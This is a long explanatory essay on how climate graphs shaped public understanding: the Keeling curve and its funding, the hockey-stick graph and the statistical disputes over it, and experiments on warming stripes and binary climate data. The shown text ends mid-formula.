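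In 2025 the Keeling curve was again under threat from Washington. In March, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency recommended cancelling the lease on the Hilo office that maintains the measurements, SpaceDaily reported. A White House budget document of 30 June proposed no money for NOAA's climate research in fiscal year 2026, which would have ended funding for the observatory (Eos, 2025). Scripps had other backers, including the philanthropic group Schmidt Sciences. Without NOAA, Scripps could look for new money to keep its instruments on the mountain, or move them elsewhere in Hawaii, though moving them would break the continuity of the record (KVIA, 2025). That spring NOAA announced the May record on social media but had not issued its usual press release by midday (Harvey, 2025, *Atmospheric CO2 buildup broke another record in May*).

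Congress rejected most of the cuts. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) reported $6.171 billion for NOAA, including money to maintain climate research, and the American Institute of Physics described the agency's funding under the final law as roughly flat. The White House then asked Congress to cut NOAA by about a third for 2027, again targeting climate research. By June 2026, a House committee had passed a bill that would give most NOAA programmes $1.3 billion more than the request, but the Senate had not yet acted, according to Grist's *What federal cuts to science funding could mean for the Great Lakes*.

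The independent records that Scripps and NOAA keep both depend on the same observatory, and a government that dislikes the result can close it.

### Howe's tragedy of knowledge

In *Behind the Curve*, the historian Joshua Howe reads the Keeling curve as the record of a tragedy, according to an article of the same name from Reed College, where he teaches. Warming takes decades, so ordinary people can't detect it and have to rely on scientists. Most scientists were uneasy about acting as advocates, and they called for more research in the belief that better information would lead to better policy. Howe calls this belief the "forcing function of knowledge", a phrase he borrows from a congressional science adviser of the 1970s. Knowledge and emissions both grew for fifty years, and for a long time the only political goal the scientists achieved was funding for further study.

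Advocacy also put scientists' jobs and funding at risk. The climatologist Stephen Schneider published a warning in 1976, appeared on the *Tonight Show*, and nearly lost his job because colleagues resented it. After James Hansen of NASA published predictions of severe sea-level rise in 1981, the Reagan administration cut off his funding. Scientists then tried to gain influence by speaking with one voice, but a few dissenters were enough to make the consensus look broken. Howe argues that because scientists and environmentalists had rested their whole case on science, their opponents could attack the science without debating policy.

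Howe accepts that rich and powerful interests blocked controls on emissions, but he still blames scientists and activists for expecting more points on the curve to drive change from the top down. An obvious objection is that no way of communicating would have stopped those interests. Howe sees some hope in the plans that American states and cities have made without the federal government.

The record supports Howe in that emissions kept growing after the data were public. But the curve itself is too harsh a test of failure. If the world cut its emissions by a tenth, the line would keep climbing, and most viewers would struggle to see any difference for several years.

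### How a 10% cut would look on the curve

Converting emissions into parts per million shows why. In 2024 the air held about 3,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at a global average of 424 ppm, so 1 ppm corresponds to about 7.8 billion tonnes. The share of emissions that stays in the air, called the *airborne fraction*, was about 0.49 over 2015–2024. The table applies both figures to the 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026 and to an amount 10% lower.

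| Step | As projected | After a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in the year | 43.3 billion tonnes | 39.0 billion tonnes |
| Rise if all of it stayed in the air (divide by 7.8) | 5.55 ppm | 5.00 ppm |
| Rise with 49% staying (multiply by 0.49) | 2.72 ppm | 2.45 ppm |

The cut lowers the year's rise by 0.27 ppm, about 4% of the 6.1 ppm swing between May and September. On a chart printed at one millimetre per ppm, the line would end about a quarter of a millimetre lower.

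The airborne fraction is an average over many years, and it probably understates the effect in the first year. Oceans and plants respond mainly to how much carbon dioxide is already in the air, so they would absorb almost as much as before, and nearly all of the 4.3 billion tonne cut in emissions would be reflected in a smaller rise in concentration. The difference would be up to 0.55 ppm, or 9% of the seasonal swing. If emissions stayed at the lower level for ten years, the curve would be roughly 3 to 5 ppm lower than it would otherwise have been, which is still less than the drop that plants cause every summer.

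The yearly rise also varies with the weather. Between 2016 and 2025, the observed rise ranged from 2.00 ppm in 2018 to 3.58 ppm in 2024, mostly because of El Niño and its cool counterpart, La Niña, which strengthens natural carbon uptake. The Met Office's forecast for 2026 has an uncertainty of ±0.55 ppm, as large as the biggest plausible effect of the 10% cut.

Carbon dioxide emissions fell in 2020 because the pandemic reduced transport and energy production. The Met Office had forecast that the atmospheric concentration would rise by 2.74 ppm that year. Once the size of the drop in emissions was clear, it lowered the forecast by 0.26 ppm, equivalent to about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, to 2.48 ppm. The observed rise was 2.52 ppm, which was close to the revised forecast but also well within the original forecast's range of 2.17 to 3.31 ppm.

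By the end of 2020 emissions were nearly back to their earlier level, yet in 2021 the concentration rose by only 2.10 ppm, less than in 2020, the year of the lockdowns. Someone trying to identify the lockdown year from the curve alone would probably pick the wrong one. Betts and his colleagues can detect the 2020 slowdown, and a longer one that began around 2012 when growth in emissions eased, only after subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño and La Niña.

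The same problem is likely to recur soon. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to dip slightly in 2026, but the Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027* expects an unprecedented El Niño to push the yearly rise towards record levels, which may make the next stretch of the curve one of the steepest so far.

### Do educated people know what would flatten it?

In a 2007 study in *Climatic Change*, John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested whether people understand how emissions of carbon dioxide relate to its concentration in the air. They gave 212 graduate students at MIT a short, plain summary based on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. It explained that natural processes were removing carbon dioxide at about half the rate at which people emitted it. The students then read a scenario in which the concentration,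 about 370 ppm in 2000, either rose slowly to 400 ppm or fell to 340 ppm, levelling off by 2100. They had to sketch the emissions and removals that would produce that scenario.

Students could answer correctly without any climate science if they understood that the concentration levels off only when emissions equal removals, just as the water in a bathtub stops rising only when it drains as fast as it flows in. Yet 84% of the students drew lines that broke this rule. Nearly two-thirds showed the concentration levelling off while emissions stayed permanently above removals. A typical student who saw the concentration rise gently and flatten drew emissions that also rose gently and flattened.

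About three-fifths of the participants had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a lack of schooling probably doesn't explain the error. They were copying the shape of one graph onto another. Some may have understood the bathtub but sketched badly. Students at one university don't represent the public, although it would be surprising if the public did much better. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggested that the error helps explain why people who worry about climate change still support waiting to act. The participants' drawings can't establish that, because people may want to wait for other reasons, such as cost.

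Someone who made the same error as most of the students would expect the Keeling curve to level off if the world held its emissions steady. But if emissions stayed at 43.3 billion tonnes a year and 49% of that continued to stay in the air, the curve would rise by about 2.7 ppm every year and reach roughly 630 ppm by 2100.

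## Why was the hockey-stick graph so widely used and so fiercely attacked?

The hockey-stick graph shows the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere in each year since 1000. Unlike the Keeling curve, which plots instrument measurements, it consists mostly of estimates, made from tree rings, ice and other natural records for the centuries before thermometers. Its line falls slightly for nine centuries, like the shaft of a hockey stick, and then turns up like the blade. The climatologists Michael Mann and Raymond Bradley and the tree-ring specialist Malcolm Hughes published a 600-year version in 1998 and the famous 1,000-year version in 1999.

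### From tree rings to a temperature line

Scientists call such natural records *proxies*. They are imperfect measures of temperature, since a tree may grow a wide ring because the summer was warm or because it was wet. In *Global-scale temperature patterns and climate forcing over the past six centuries*, Mann, Bradley and Hughes (1998) estimated past temperatures from proxies in four steps.

1. *Find the main patterns.* They took thermometer records from 1,082 points around the world and applied principal component analysis. This technique replaces many series with a few weighted combinations. The first combination captures as much of the shared variation as possible, the next captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Here the first was largely the century's warming, and it accounted for 73% of the variation in the hemisphere's average.

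2. *Calibrate.* For 1902 to 1980, when thermometers and proxies overlap, they calculated how closely each proxy followed each pattern.

3. *Work backwards.* For each earlier year, they looked for the mix of patterns that best fitted the proxy values, and converted it into an average temperature.

4. *Verify.* They compared the results with thermometer readings from 1854 to 1901, which they had held back.

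The test score for the hockey-stick graph's temperature estimates was 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy², where y is the measured temperature and ŷ the estimate, both as differences from the 1902–1980 average. A perfect match scores 1. A score of 0 means the estimates did no better than guessing the 1902–1980 average every year.

The further back they went, the fewer records they had and the less they could recover.

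| Reconstruction back to | Records available | Patterns recovered | Hemispheric variation matched in the test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 112 | 11 | 70–80% |
| 1700 | 74 | 5 | 60–70% |
| 1600 | 57 | 4 | 53% |
| 1400 | 22 | 1 | 40–50% |
| 1000 | 12 | 1 | 34% |

Mann, Bradley and Hughes stopped their 1998 reconstruction at 1400 because sparser networks of records showed little skill. *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium* (Mann, Bradley and Hughes, 1999) went back to 1000 with twelve records. They widened the uncertainty band because they found that their method missed about five times as much slow, century-scale variation as random error would explain. The paper's subtitle was "Inferences, Uncertainties, and Limitations", which Bradley later highlighted on a slide that UCAR's *Paleoclimate Reconstructions* reproduces.

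### What the shaft and the blade rest on

The blade of the hockey stick depends on thermometer readings. Many of the proxy series end around 1980, so the last two decades of the graph are instrument readings. The proxies also rise between 1902 and 1980, but that isn't independent evidence of warming, because the team had fitted them to thermometer readings from those same years.

The shaft rests on much less evidence. Of the twelve records that reach back to 1000, only one closely followed the main twentieth-century temperature pattern. This was the first principal component of 28 North American tree-ring series, and without it the reconstruction had no skill. Its most heavily weighted trees grow high in the western United States, where some had grown faster than local warming could explain, perhaps because of extra carbon dioxide. From the nineteenth century onwards the series diverged from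 a group of trees near the northern treeline, so Mann and colleagues treated the gap as an effect of carbon dioxide and subtracted it. This was a reasonable guess, and they wrote that relying on this one series "demands circumspection".

The differences along the shaft are also small. Before the twentieth century, the century averages range from 0.21 °C below the 1902–1980 level, in the nineteenth century, to 0.04 °C below it, in the eleventh and twelfth. The twentieth-century average was 0.07 °C above that level, within one standard error of the eleventh and twelfth centuries. The paper says that no definitive statement is possible before 1400. It made a stronger claim about the latest decade, which was 0.45 °C above the 1902–1980 level. The warmest earlier decade, 1166–1175, was 0.11 °C above it, nearly two standard errors lower. The paper concluded that the 1990s were "likely" the warmest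 decade of the millennium.

### How the IPCC made one curve into a symbol

Jones and colleagues (2009) recount that the IPCC illustrated the past thousand years of temperatures with a schematic drawing in 1990, then dropped it in its 1992 supplement. Earlier reconstructions had shown medieval temperatures as high as recent ones or higher, according to EBSCO's *Hockey stick graph*, so the new graph's nearly flat shaft was newsworthy.

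The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001) printed the new graph in its first figure, directly below the thermometer record, which helps explain the graph's success. Thermometers showed a rise of about 0.6 °C over the twentieth century. That sounds minor, but it looks like a break when it follows nine flat centuries. The caption stated that uncertainties grow further back in time, and a grey band showed the 95% range. The report defined "likely" as a 66–90% chance.

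The IPCC's full *Working Group I* report compared the graph with two other reconstructions, by Phil Jones and colleagues and by Keith Briffa. In the seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries, one or the other fell outside the uncertainty band of Mann's curve. The IPCC attributed much of the difference to the seasons and latitudes each reconstruction covered. *The IPCC's reductive Common Era temperature history* (Esper, Smerdon and colleagues, 2024) argues that printing a single curve in the Summary was unnecessary and may have given the impression that few uncertainties remained. Mann also helped write the chapter that assessed his own work, which was normal for the IPCC but gave critics something to object to.

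Many people who reused the graph kept the line and dropped the grey band, which made the temperature in 1100 look as certain as the temperature in 1990. The graph had shown that the 1990s were probably warmer than anything in a wide range of earlier estimates. Without the band, it seemed to show that temperatures were flat until humans changed them. Critics could then claim that the uncertainty about medieval warmth had been hidden, although the original graph included it. Other versions were even less cautious. *Northern Hemisphere Temperature Extrapolated to the Range of IPCC Estimates* (Oldfield and Alverson, 2002) extended the graph to 2100 and added the IPCC's projections on an axis running up to 6 °C, a scale on which the disputed few tenths of a degree in the Middle Ages are hard to see.

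### The dispute over centring

Stephen McIntyre, a semi-retired mineral industry consultant, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, published their first critique in 2003. Their most influential critique, *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (2005), concerned how Mann's team had condensed 70 North American tree-ring series into a few principal components for the 1998 reconstruction, to keep one densely sampled region from outweighing the others.

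Analysts normally start by subtracting from each series its average over the whole period, but Mann's team subtracted the average for 1902–1980. This matters because the method gives most weight to series whose values are furthest from zero. Suppose a series is 0 from 1400 to 1901 and 1 from 1902 to 1980. Its average over all 581 years is 0.136, and its squared distances from that average add up to 502 × 0.136² + 79 × 0.864², or about 68. The 502 earlier years are all 1 below the 1902–1980 average, so the squared distances from that average add up to 502. Centring on 1902–1980 therefore makes this series count for about seven times as much, while a series with no twentieth-century change gains nothing.

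McIntyre and McKitrick tested the effect on "red noise", random series in which each year resembles the year before, so that the line wanders without a real trend. They generated 70 such series in each of 10,000 runs. The first component had a clear hockey-stick shape, pointing up or down, in 15.3% of runs with normal centring and in over 99% with the 1998 centring. In the real data, 15 sites of high-altitude bristlecone and foxtail pines accounted for 93% of the variance in the first component. One of them, Sheep Mountain, had 390 times the weight of the least weighted site.

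This was an error, but the simulations don't show that the 1998 result was noise. With the same flawed centring, the first component of the random networks typically explained 13% of the variance, and it explained no more than 23% in 99% of runs. For the real trees it explained 38%, so the pines did share a pattern, whether or not warmth had caused it.

Huybers (2005), in *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"*, reproduced the bias but also found a problem with McIntyre and McKitrick's correction. They had centred the series properly but had not rescaled them to equal variance, which pushed the same 15 sites down by about half. Huybers compared the three treatments using a hockey-stick index, defined as the 1902–1980 average minus the full average, divided by the standard deviation.

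| Treatment of each tree-ring series | Hockey-stick index | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Mann and colleagues: centred and scaled on 1902–1980 | 1.6 | 38% |
| McIntyre and McKitrick: centred on 1400–1980, not rescaled | 0.3 | 19% |
| Huybers: centred and scaled on 1400–1980 | 0.8 | 17% |

Huybers also pointed out that a plain average of the 70 records hardly changes under any of the three, and suggested using averages in future.

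The critics also charged that the fifteenth-century part of the reconstruction was not statistically significant. Its test score was 0.51, and they calculated that noise could score as high as 0.59. Huybers found that their code had failed to scale the noise to the variance of the thermometer record. With that step restored, the significance threshold fell back to about 0, as Mann's team had said. McIntyre and McKitrick published a reply in the same journal. In *Reply to Huybers #1* (2005), on his blog Climate Audit, McIntyre complained of "disinformation" about a supposed "MM reconstruction". Their paper had tested the Mann team's reconstruction and had not offered one of its own.

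One of their points still held after the correction. In their emulation, the reconstruction's squared correlation with temperatures in the test years was only 0.02, so it missed almost all the year-to-year variation. Defenders usually reply that correlation ignores whether the average level is right, which matters more for comparing centuries. That is true, but matching the average level alone is weak support for the reconstruction.

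In the RealClimate post *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005), Mann denied that the centring had produced the hockey-stick shape. With normal centring, the pines' pattern drops from the first component to the fourth, and his side argued that a proper analysis would keep enough components to include it. Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann reran the reconstruction in 2007 and concluded that the early fifteenth century should be about 0.05 to 0.10 °C warmer, which did not change the main conclusion. It remained uncertain whether the pines record temperature, a doubt Mann and colleagues had raised themselves in 1999.

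### Two panels and many more reconstructions

The scientific dispute reached the US Congress in 2005, when Representative Joe Barton demanded the three scientists' data, methods and personal information. Sherwood Boehlert, a fellow Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, called this a "misguided and illegitimate investigation", according to Encyclopedia.pub, and asked the National Research Council for an independent review.

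The council's panel, led by the climate scientist Gerald North, published its findings in *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (National Academies, 2006). The report credits the 1998 paper with the first systematic statistical synthesis of several kinds of proxy. The panel agreed that the centring was wrong but thought it had little effect on the final curve. It had high confidence that recent decades were warmer than any comparable period in the previous four centuries, and less confidence in temperature reconstructions for the period before 1600. It considered it "plausible" that recent decades were the warmest of the millennium, but had even less confidence in claims about single decades or years, such as the 1990s and 1998.

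Barton's side commissioned its own report from the statistician Edward Wegman. He endorsed the centring criticism but didn't calculate a corrected reconstruction. He also mapped Mann's co-authors and argued that the field was too closely knit to review itself. Critics later found copied passages in his report, and in 2011 a journal retracted a paper based on the co-author analysis. Summaries of the two panels still differ. Encyclopedia.pub says the North panel supported Mann with qualifications, while EBSCO says both panels upheld many of the critics' findings. Both summaries can be defended, because the critics were largely right about the centring step but largely wrong about how much it affected the reconstruction.

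Other teams meanwhile produced their own reconstructions, and the IPCC plotted twelve in its 2007 report and fifteen in 2013. Esper and colleagues report that these still showed recent decades as likely unprecedented in the past one to two thousand years, but that the 1999 curve had the smallest swings before the instrumental period of any in the 2007 set. Others had a range of more than 1 °C outside the tropics, with a much colder Little Ice Age between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. Mann's claim in Penn State's *Iconic graph at center of climate debate* that dozens of later reconstructions are "all very similar to ours" holds for the blade (the recent warming) but much less for the shaft (the centuries before it).

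The agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears from the number of curves, since many teams use the same few long records, especially before 1400. In the largest recent effort, the international consortium PAGES 2k applied several statistical methods to one shared network of proxies in 2019. The IPCC's 2021 report combined 7,000 estimates from seven of those methods into one line, with an uncertainty band of nearly constant width back to the year 1. Esper and colleagues call that band unrealistically narrow, because about 95% of the proxy data available for 1800 are missing for the year 1. Several Northern Hemisphere reconstructions show a cold sixth century that the 2021 line lacks.

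### From the method to the man

Much of the fight was about whom to believe. Turner (2011), in *Scientific Ethos and Climate Science Controversy*, followed it from 2003 to 2005 through academic papers, the press and two rival blogs. McIntyre founded Climate Audit to argue his case and demand that climate scientists release their data and code. Mann and others founded RealClimate, where he hoped to be "an honest broker". McIntyre's authority as an auditor came from checking other people's work, while Mann's as a broker came from expertise, so readers had to decide which role they trusted before they considered the statistics. Each side also looked for bad motives in the other. Mann said in Scientific American's *Behind the Hockey Stick* that many sceptics had money from petroleum interests, while McIntyre and McKitrick stated in their paper that they had neither sought nor received funding.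 Turner deliberately leaves aside who was right.

In November 2009 a hacker published emails from the University of East Anglia's climate research unit. Sceptics seized on messages about the hockey stick, some of which appeared to show IPCC authors privately doubting its statistics. The most quoted message, from Jones, concerned another graph, in which he had joined thermometer readings to tree-ring series to "hide the decline" in one set of trees that stopped following temperature after about 1960. A review led by Muir Russell for the university found in 2010 that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt, but that they had been too slow to share data and that Jones's graph was misleading. Penn State, which employed Mann at the time and so had an interest in the result, cleared him of misconduct, and the National Science Foundation's investigators reached the same conclusion.

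Walsh (2010), in *Before Climategate*, thought that the most common and angriest attacks after the hack treated the scientists' involvement in politics as proof that their findings were unsound, rather than disputing the data. She attributes this to an American expectation that scientists should supply facts and leave values to others. Saying that fossil fuels cause warming implies that somebody should burn less, so a scientist who says it seems to break this rule without recommending anything. Walsh illustrates her claim with blog posts but does not count the attacks, so it is an informed impression.

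The personal attacks ended up in court. In 2012 Rand Simberg, on a blog of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared Mann to a convicted child abuser who had worked at Penn State. Mark Steyn quoted the comparison on *National Review*'s website and called the graph fraudulent. Mann sued for defamation, and in February 2024 a jury in Washington, D.C., found both writers liable. It awarded him $1 from each in compensation, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn. In January 2025 the court ordered Mann to pay about $530,000 of the legal costs of *National Review*, which was no longer a defendant. In March the judge cut Steyn's punitive damages to $5,000 and sanctioned Mann and his lawyers for misleading the jury about grant money Mann had lost. The defamation verdict doesn't settle whether the graph's temperature estimates are accurate.

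### A target that the case for warming did not need

Scientific American described the sceptics' reasoning around 2005: "Take down Mann, it seemed, and the rest of the IPCC's conclusions" would follow. They would not, because the Summary for Policymakers also lists evidence that doesn't rely on tree rings. It includes 0.6 °C of warming in the thermometer record, a tenth less snow cover since the late 1960s, retreating mountain glaciers, 10 to 15% less spring and summer sea ice in the north since the 1950s, and a sea level 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher over the century. The physics of carbon dioxide doesn't rely on tree rings either. A warm twelfth century would matter for estimating how much the climate varies naturally, but it wouldn't show what caused the warming in the twentieth.

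Supporters of climate policy had let the graph stand for the whole argument, so an error in one step of its construction could look like an error in climate science. The same error in one of the fifteen curves of 2013 would have concerned only specialists. The graph was also easy to attack because few people could check it. NOAA can check Scripps's carbon dioxide readings against its own, but two competent statisticians can treat the same 70 tree-ring series differently, and one can get an index of 0.3 and the other 1.6. Lay readers who can't follow the difference have to judge the people involved, three of whom had their names on the graph. *Visualizing Climate Change*, a 2026 paper for the Edinburgh meeting of historians of science, contrasts the suspicion that the statistics aroused in some people with others' enthusiasm for such an easily understood picture.

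The hockey-stick graph was both widely used and fiercely attacked because the IPCC's 2001 Summary showed a single curve. The IPCC could have printed three, with their disagreements visible, and critics of one would then have had to explain the others. But the graphs of 2007 and 2013, which showed many curves, never became famous. "And still the Hockey Stick remains the iconic graph," Mann told a scientific meeting in 2012 or soon after, when dozens of alternatives were available.

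## Do warming stripes change what people know or do?

Many people who reprinted the hockey-stick graph left out its grey uncertainty band. In 2018 Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, published a temperature graph with no band, axes, numbers or words. His warming stripes show each year since 1850 as a vertical bar, from mostly blue on the left to dark red on the right. Shendruk (2026), in *No axes, no labels, no numbers*, calls them probably the best-known visual shorthand for climate change, but thinks that as a chart they do "a lot of things wrong".

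### How a year becomes a stripe

Hawkins colours each year's bar by the difference between that year's average global temperature and the average for a baseline period. Years below the baseline are blue and years above it are red, with darker shades for larger differences. Voilà's *Do you really understand the influential warming stripes?* (2019) traces the eight blues and eight reds to ColorBrewer, a tool for choosing map colours. All the bars are the same height, so only colour shows the temperature.

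Warming stripes contain data, despite the slogan "No words. No numbers. No graphs." in the University of Reading's *What are the stripes?*. Hawkins, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Warming stripes spark climate conversations* that the stripes condense more than a billion thermometer readings into one value a year. A line graph of the same series would plot the same values. The stripes have no key for turning a colour back into a temperature, and they don't show how uncertain the early years are.

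Hawkins left these things out on purpose. In a 2018 post on his blog, Climate Lab Book, he wrote that he had removed "superfluous information" so that people could see the changes "simply and undeniably". When readers asked for a scale, he replied that he could add one but wanted to keep the images as simple as possible. He was partly inspired by a blanket his colleague Ellie Highwood had crocheted in 2017, with a coloured stripe for each year's temperature. Joan Sheldon, an estuary scientist, had used the same technique in 2015.

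### Where blue turns to red

The stripes seem to show the world passing from a cool period to a hot one, at a point that depends on the baseline. A year that was 0.3°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average gets a red stripe if that average is the baseline. If the baseline is a later average that is, say, 0.5°C higher, the same year is 0.2°C cooler than the baseline and gets a blue stripe.

Hawkins first used the 1971–2000 average as the baseline. He told Voilà that this period "roughly represents the mid-point in the warming so far", which makes equally dark blues and reds appear. The global stripes now use 1961–2010. *What are warming stripes?*, by the research group Climate Central, gives 1901–2000 for most American locations. The world was cooler in that period, so that baseline turns more of the recent years red.

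The range of the colour scale also affects how large a change appears. An older guide to the stripes, copied in resilience2to1's *Warming stripe*, gives the global scale as −0.7°C to +0.7°C. If sixteen shades divide that range equally, each covers about 0.09°C, so small differences are easy to see. For individual countries, the scale extends 2.6 standard deviations either side of the baseline. The standard deviation measures how much the local temperature usually varies from year to year, so the darkest red stands for a larger change in Canada than in Chile.

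Temperatures can also rise beyond the range of a fixed color scale. The Arctic has warmed so fast that it "broke the color scale", according to Smith College's *warming stripes*, and Hawkins had to devise another. He and his colleagues used a wider scale for a version that continues to 2090. On that chart, 2024 eventually looks like a cold year if the world delays cutting emissions, although it was the hottest year on record when they wrote.

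None of these choices changes how the years rank from coolest to warmest. But the designer decides where the visible edge falls, just as NASA sets the edge of the ozone hole at 220 Dobson units.

### How far the stripes have spread

The stripes first appeared in public at the Hay literary festival in Wales in May 2018, and television weather presenters took them up that June. A year later the University of Reading launched a website where anyone could download stripes for their own country. The university's submission to the UK's assessment of university research, *Communicating climate change through spirals and stripes visualisations*, reports a million downloads by 180,000 visitors in the first week. *The Economist* put the stripes on its cover in September 2019, and several members of Congress wore them as badges at the 2020 State of the Union address. By 2025 hundreds of weather presenters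 in more than 40 countries had shown them on air.

In June 2026 a group of brands used the blue-to-red pattern in advertisements on 52 screens in 30 German shopping centres. invidis' *Climad-Kampagne* (2026) puts the campaign's reach at 63 million gross contacts, which count a shopper once for each exposure. The World Meteorological Organization also used the stripes in the logo for its 75th anniversary.

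These figures measure how often people could have seen the stripes, and most come from organisations that promote them. A survey in Hawkins's own country suggests that fewer people had noticed them. *Know Your Stripes?* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 211 of 315 British adults surveyed in August 2024 said they had not seen a stripe graph before the study. Some had probably seen one on a scarf or a building and forgotten it, or had not known that it was a graph.

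### What viewers learned

As far as Dawson and colleagues know, their two studies are the first to test how warming stripes affect lay people. They recruited participants for both on the online platform Prolific. In the first study, they randomly assigned 104 people to see no graph, 105 to see the usual blue and red stripes, and 106 to see the same data in yellow and purple. They told viewers that the image showed how the Earth's temperature had changed, and they left it on the screen during most of the questions. The table's willingness scores for the two stripe groups are averages of the seven answers that the paper reports separately.

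| | No graph | Blue–red stripes | Yellow–purple stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed warming since 1850 | 6.43°C | 7.63°C | 6.31°C |
| Guessed warming from now to 2050 | 5.69°C | 7.09°C | 5.84°C |
| Agreement that temperatures will become dangerous this century (0–10) | 7.35 | 7.62 | 7.63 |
| Trust in the graph's information (0–10) | n/a | 5.70 | 4.42 |
| Willingness to act on climate change (0–10) | 6.23 | 5.92 | 5.42 |

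The average guess for warming since 1850 was 6.79°C, about six times the true figure of 1.1°C. Participants answered on a slider from −20°C to 20°C, which may have made 6 or 7 seem like a moderate answer. Only 17% chose 0, 1 or 2°C, which the researchers counted as accurate, although an answer of 0 meant no warming at all.

The differences between the three groups' guesses of how much the world has warmed were small enough to be due to chance. But among the 211 people who had never seen stripes before the study, those shown stripes guessed 7.47°C, against 5.88°C for those shown no graph. This is probably because the change from dark blue to dark red looks large, and the picture doesn't show how many degrees it represents. Dawson and colleagues suggest that overestimates could be reassuring. Someone who believes that the world has already warmed by 7°C may not worry about a forecast of another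 2.5°C.

The stripes did not significantly change people's judgements of the risk, feelings such as fear and sadness, or the share of public money they would spend on the environment. Participants who saw no graph rated the danger above 7 out of 10, so many were already worried. Voilà's designers had argued that the stripes rely on what viewers already know and expect, and might not have worked 25 years earlier. If so, the stripes would add little for an audience like this one.

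Colour did affect how much people trusted the data. Viewers rated the yellow and purple version less trustworthy and less accurate, although both versions showed the same temperatures.

In October 2024 the researchers recruited another 315 British adults and compared three versions of the stripes that Hawkins offers on his website. One had no labels, one had dates, and one had dates and a temperature axis.

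| | No labels | Dates only | Dates and temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed warming since 1850 | 6.20°C | 7.31°C | 4.86°C |
| Share guessing 0, 1 or 2°C | 25.7% | 17.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessed warming from now to 2050 | 6.42°C | 7.20°C | 5.35°C |
| Helpfulness of the graph (0–10) | 5.51 | 5.45 | 6.59 |
| Willingness to act (0–10) | 5.85 | 5.76 | 5.71 |

The share of accurate guesses doubled when the graph had temperature labels, and people liked this version better. But its bars also varied in height, so the labels, the shape or both could explain the results. Participants could see the graph while they answered, and may have forgotten the figure an hour later. Nearly half still answered incorrectly, even with an axis from −0.9°C to 0.9°C. In both studies, people who scored higher on a short test of graph reading tended to make lower, more accurate guesses.

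Better knowledge made no difference to risk perception, feelings or willingness to act. In the second study, people who guessed higher past warming were slightly more willing to act, by 0.07 points on a 10-point scale for each extra degree. If that link is causal, correcting a guess of 6°C to 1°C would lower willingness to act by about a third of a point. The first study found no such link, so the possible conflict between informing people and motivating them remains speculative.

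### Did stripes make people less willing to act?

The paper's most surprising claim is that stripes reduced willingness to act. The researchers asked about seven steps, including flying 20% less, using less energy at home and voting for a party that would tax fossil fuels. People who saw either set of stripes scored 5.67 on average, while those who saw none scored 6.23.

The statistical evidence for this drop is weaker than it looks. Dawson and colleagues report t(313) = 1.91 and p = 0.029, where t is the difference divided by its standard error and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the stripes had no effect. With 313 degrees of freedom, that t gives p = 0.029 only in a one-tailed test, which counts differences in one direction. Counting both directions gives p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A one-tailed test is reasonable when researchers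 have predicted the direction in advance, but this team had expected blue and red stripes to raise willingness. Their comparison of all three groups also found no significant difference.

Their regression supports the claim better. It estimates the effect of seeing stripes while holding nine other variables constant, including worldview and anxiety about the environment. The estimate is −0.52 with a standard error of 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to −0.09. Because the regression explains half the variation in willingness, it can detect a smaller effect than the simple comparison. But the researchers describe it as exploratory, and some of the variables, such as feelings and temperature guesses, are answers people gave after seeing the stripes. If the stripes changed those answers, holding them constant could distort the estimate.

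Most of the drop also came from the yellow and purple stripes, a version that nobody uses. People who saw them scored 0.81 points below the group without a graph. For the familiar blue and red stripes, the gap was 0.31 points, about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. Dawson and colleagues suggest that red may act as an unconscious stop signal, but the bigger drop occurred without any red, which counts against that explanation. They also suggest that the stripes make people feel helpless or direct their attention to the past. The second study could not test for the drop because everyone in it saw a graph. The evidence is good enough to doubt that stripes make people more willing to act, but not to conclude that they make people less willing.

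### Frozen lakes and imaginary breaks

Other research suggests why the stripes might still be striking. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, noticed that the town's Lake Carnegie had stopped freezing and that older residents missed skating on it. This led to the experiment with a fictional town whose lake freezes less and less often. Liu, Snell and colleagues describe it in full in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*.

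Researchers recruited 799 Americans and paired the lake and temperature charts, matching the correlation between year and outcome so that neither showed a stronger trend. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the lake chart rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5, against 6.6 for the temperature chart. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025), reports the difference as 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.54. Viewers of the lake chart also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

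Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no data make a gradual change look sudden. In a second experiment, with 398 people, 73% of those who saw a lake chart reported a marked break in the pattern, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had generated both kinds of data from a steady trend, so there were no real breaks. People who believed they had seen a break rated the effect of climate change higher.

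To explain this, the team built a statistical model that calculates how probable it is that a break falls after each year *i*:

P(break after *i* | data) ∝ P(data | break after *i*) × P(break after *i*)

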